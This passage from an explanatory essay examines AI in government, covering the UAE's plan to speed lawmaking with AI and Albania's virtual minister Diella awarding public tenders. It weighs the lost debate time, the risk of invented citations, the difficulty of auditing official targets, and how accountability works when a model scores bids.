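The promised 70% cut in lawmaking time covers research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. Suppose a law now takes 300 days, with 120 for research and drafting, 60 for evaluation, and 120 for debate and enactment. A 70% cut would leave 90 days. Even if AI did all the research, drafting and evaluation instantly, debate and enactment would have to shrink from 120 days to 90.

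Some supporters see less debate as an advantage. In Legal Cheek's *Making legislative system ‘faster and more precise’* (2025), Hesham Elrafei, who drafts laws in the UAE, contrasts the new approach with parliaments where laws get stuck in "endless political debates". Those debates also give elected members a chance to refuse a bill. Such delays are less of a problem in the UAE, where the government had already updated 90% of federal legislation by January 2026, while the AI system was still in development, according to WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

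Amending laws faster also leaves less time to learn whether they work. Suppose late renewals fall from 20% in spring to 12% in summer after the licence rule changes. If they fell from 19% to 13% the year before, when the rule didn't change, the new rule probably explains only about two of the eight percentage points. If the government changes the rule again in autumn, it never gets a full year of data on either version.

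The government can reply that slow lawmaking does harm too. A shopkeeper shouldn't have to wait a year for officials to correct a pointless rule, and software can find contradictions between laws that no one person has read in full. The white paper also prioritizes coherent and clear law over speed. But Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects businesses to face more frequent changes, and small firms may struggle to keep up.

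Critics also worry about reliability. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere warned that generative AI can invent information, so a draft could cite a ruling that doesn't exist. Specialists are supposed to catch these errors, but automation bias makes this harder if drafts arrive quickly and usually look right. The specialists' approval also matters legally, because French and EU judges set limits on systems that write their own rules, and those limits depend on genuine human control.

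Most of the checks in the UAE are inside the executive. A new AI and Data Authority, which reports to the cabinet, sets standards for federal bodies and checks their compliance, and it also runs national data platforms. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* notes that the country has no general AI law. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), Sultan AlRaeesi, a policy specialist in a state training programme, welcomes the AI adviser to the cabinet but wants clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

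Some of the official targets would be difficult to audit. The strategy approved in November aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. If 80% of outputs are correct now, accuracy can't rise by 90% because it would exceed 100%, but cutting errors by 90% would raise it to 98%. An auditor would need to know which calculation the government means and who decides what counts as correct.

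Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that AI in lawmaking can either concentrate power or spread it, depending on who controls it. The same software could help legislators find the weak points in a government bill. The UAE plans to give its legislators access in 2027, but the cabinet's secretariat runs the project and legislators can't ultimately block a law, so access alone would change little.

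### Diella and public tenders

Diella began in 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The Greek news site Reporter.gr noted that the government had given no details about how people would supervise Diella or about the risk of manipulation.

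Albania's information technology agency, AKSHI, built the chatbot, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*. It runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud, according to Asia Times. The same article quotes the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj, who calls it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system" and complains that the public doesn't know what data it relies on or who maintains it.

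Rama argues that software has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, whereas fair dealing is difficult in what he calls a country of cousins. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) adds that the EU expects Albania to fight corruption before it can join, and that Rama wants it to join by 2030. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

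Software might remove some opportunities for bribery, since an official who doesn't choose the winning bidder has less to offer in return for a bribe. But people still choose the criteria for scoring bids, such as price and quality.

| | Price score | Quality score | Total if price counts 60% | Total if price counts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 90 | 60 | 78 | 72 |
| Bidder B | 70 | 85 | 76 | 79 |

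Someone who wants firm B to win can lower the weight on price before the tender opens. The software will then apply the rule impartially and B will win. Publishing the weights would help, but an official could still write the specification so that only one firm can score well.

Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. A year after Diella's appointment, the agency that built it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). A system built to avoid corrupt officials may therefore still depend on an agency whose own tenders prosecutors distrust, although the allegation doesn't show that anyone misused Diella or that it ever chose a supplier.

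### Whether a virtual minister can be responsible

Albania's constitution requires ministers to answer questions from members of parliament within three weeks. In September 2025 the government presented parliament with a speech by Diella defending the appointment against the objection that a minister must be human. Opposition members protested, but Rama's majority approved his government the same day.

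A chatbot's answers to members of parliament aren't testimony, because they may not describe how the software scored a bid and may change with the wording of the question. To find out why a company won a contract, members would need the scores, the criteria and the system's logs, along with an official who can explain them and face consequences for misleading parliament.

Dismissal doesn't work in the usual way either. Rama could switch Diella off at any time, but AKSHI could return the same model to service under another name, and the prospect of losing office can't make software more careful, so the threat has to apply to a person. The presidential decree of September 2025 made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella, so parliament can question him about it and, if a majority agrees, remove him. This makes responsibility clearer than it is for many government models,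 although it leaves the title of minister with little purpose.

Diella has prompted a lawsuit, though not about tenders. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, says she agreed only to an assistant on e-Albania, under a contract that expired at the end of 2025. She sued the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, AKSHI and a private company, according to the Greek news site Newsit. A government spokeswoman called the suit absurd but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. Ta Nea reports that Bisha wants €1 million, and that early in 2026 Tirana's administrative court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue.

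Diella has no money to pay damages and no legal standing, so Bisha didn't sue it. A company that lost a tender would likewise have to challenge the public body that ran the tender. This would be harder for the company than for Bisha, who could see her own face on the screen, because the company would need records to find out whether the software had treated it unfairly.

Those records could become essential if the supplier updates the model. Suppose the system in the example sets the quality score by reading each bidder's written proposal, and price counts for 60% of the total. A new model gives B's proposal 92 instead of 85, which raises B's total from 76 to 78.8. B now beats A's 78, although neither bidder nor any Albanian official has changed anything. If the model changed between the scoring of the two proposals, the bidders weren't judged on the same basis.

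OpenAI or Microsoft would answer to the agency under its contract, but Albanian voters can't remove either company. Rama would have to answer to parliament, and a claim that nobody told him about the update would only show that his government didn't control the system. Because leaving a supplier is difficult, as Britain's experience shows, he would have less power to demand notice of updates. The UAE may face the same problem, since 17 outside partners have joined its new platform, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026).

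Because a tender lasts a limited time, an agency could fix the model version before opening the bids and keep it until the deadline for appeals passes. It could also publish the criteria beforehand and have a named official sign the award. If the supplier won't guarantee a fixed version for the whole period, officials should score the bids themselves.
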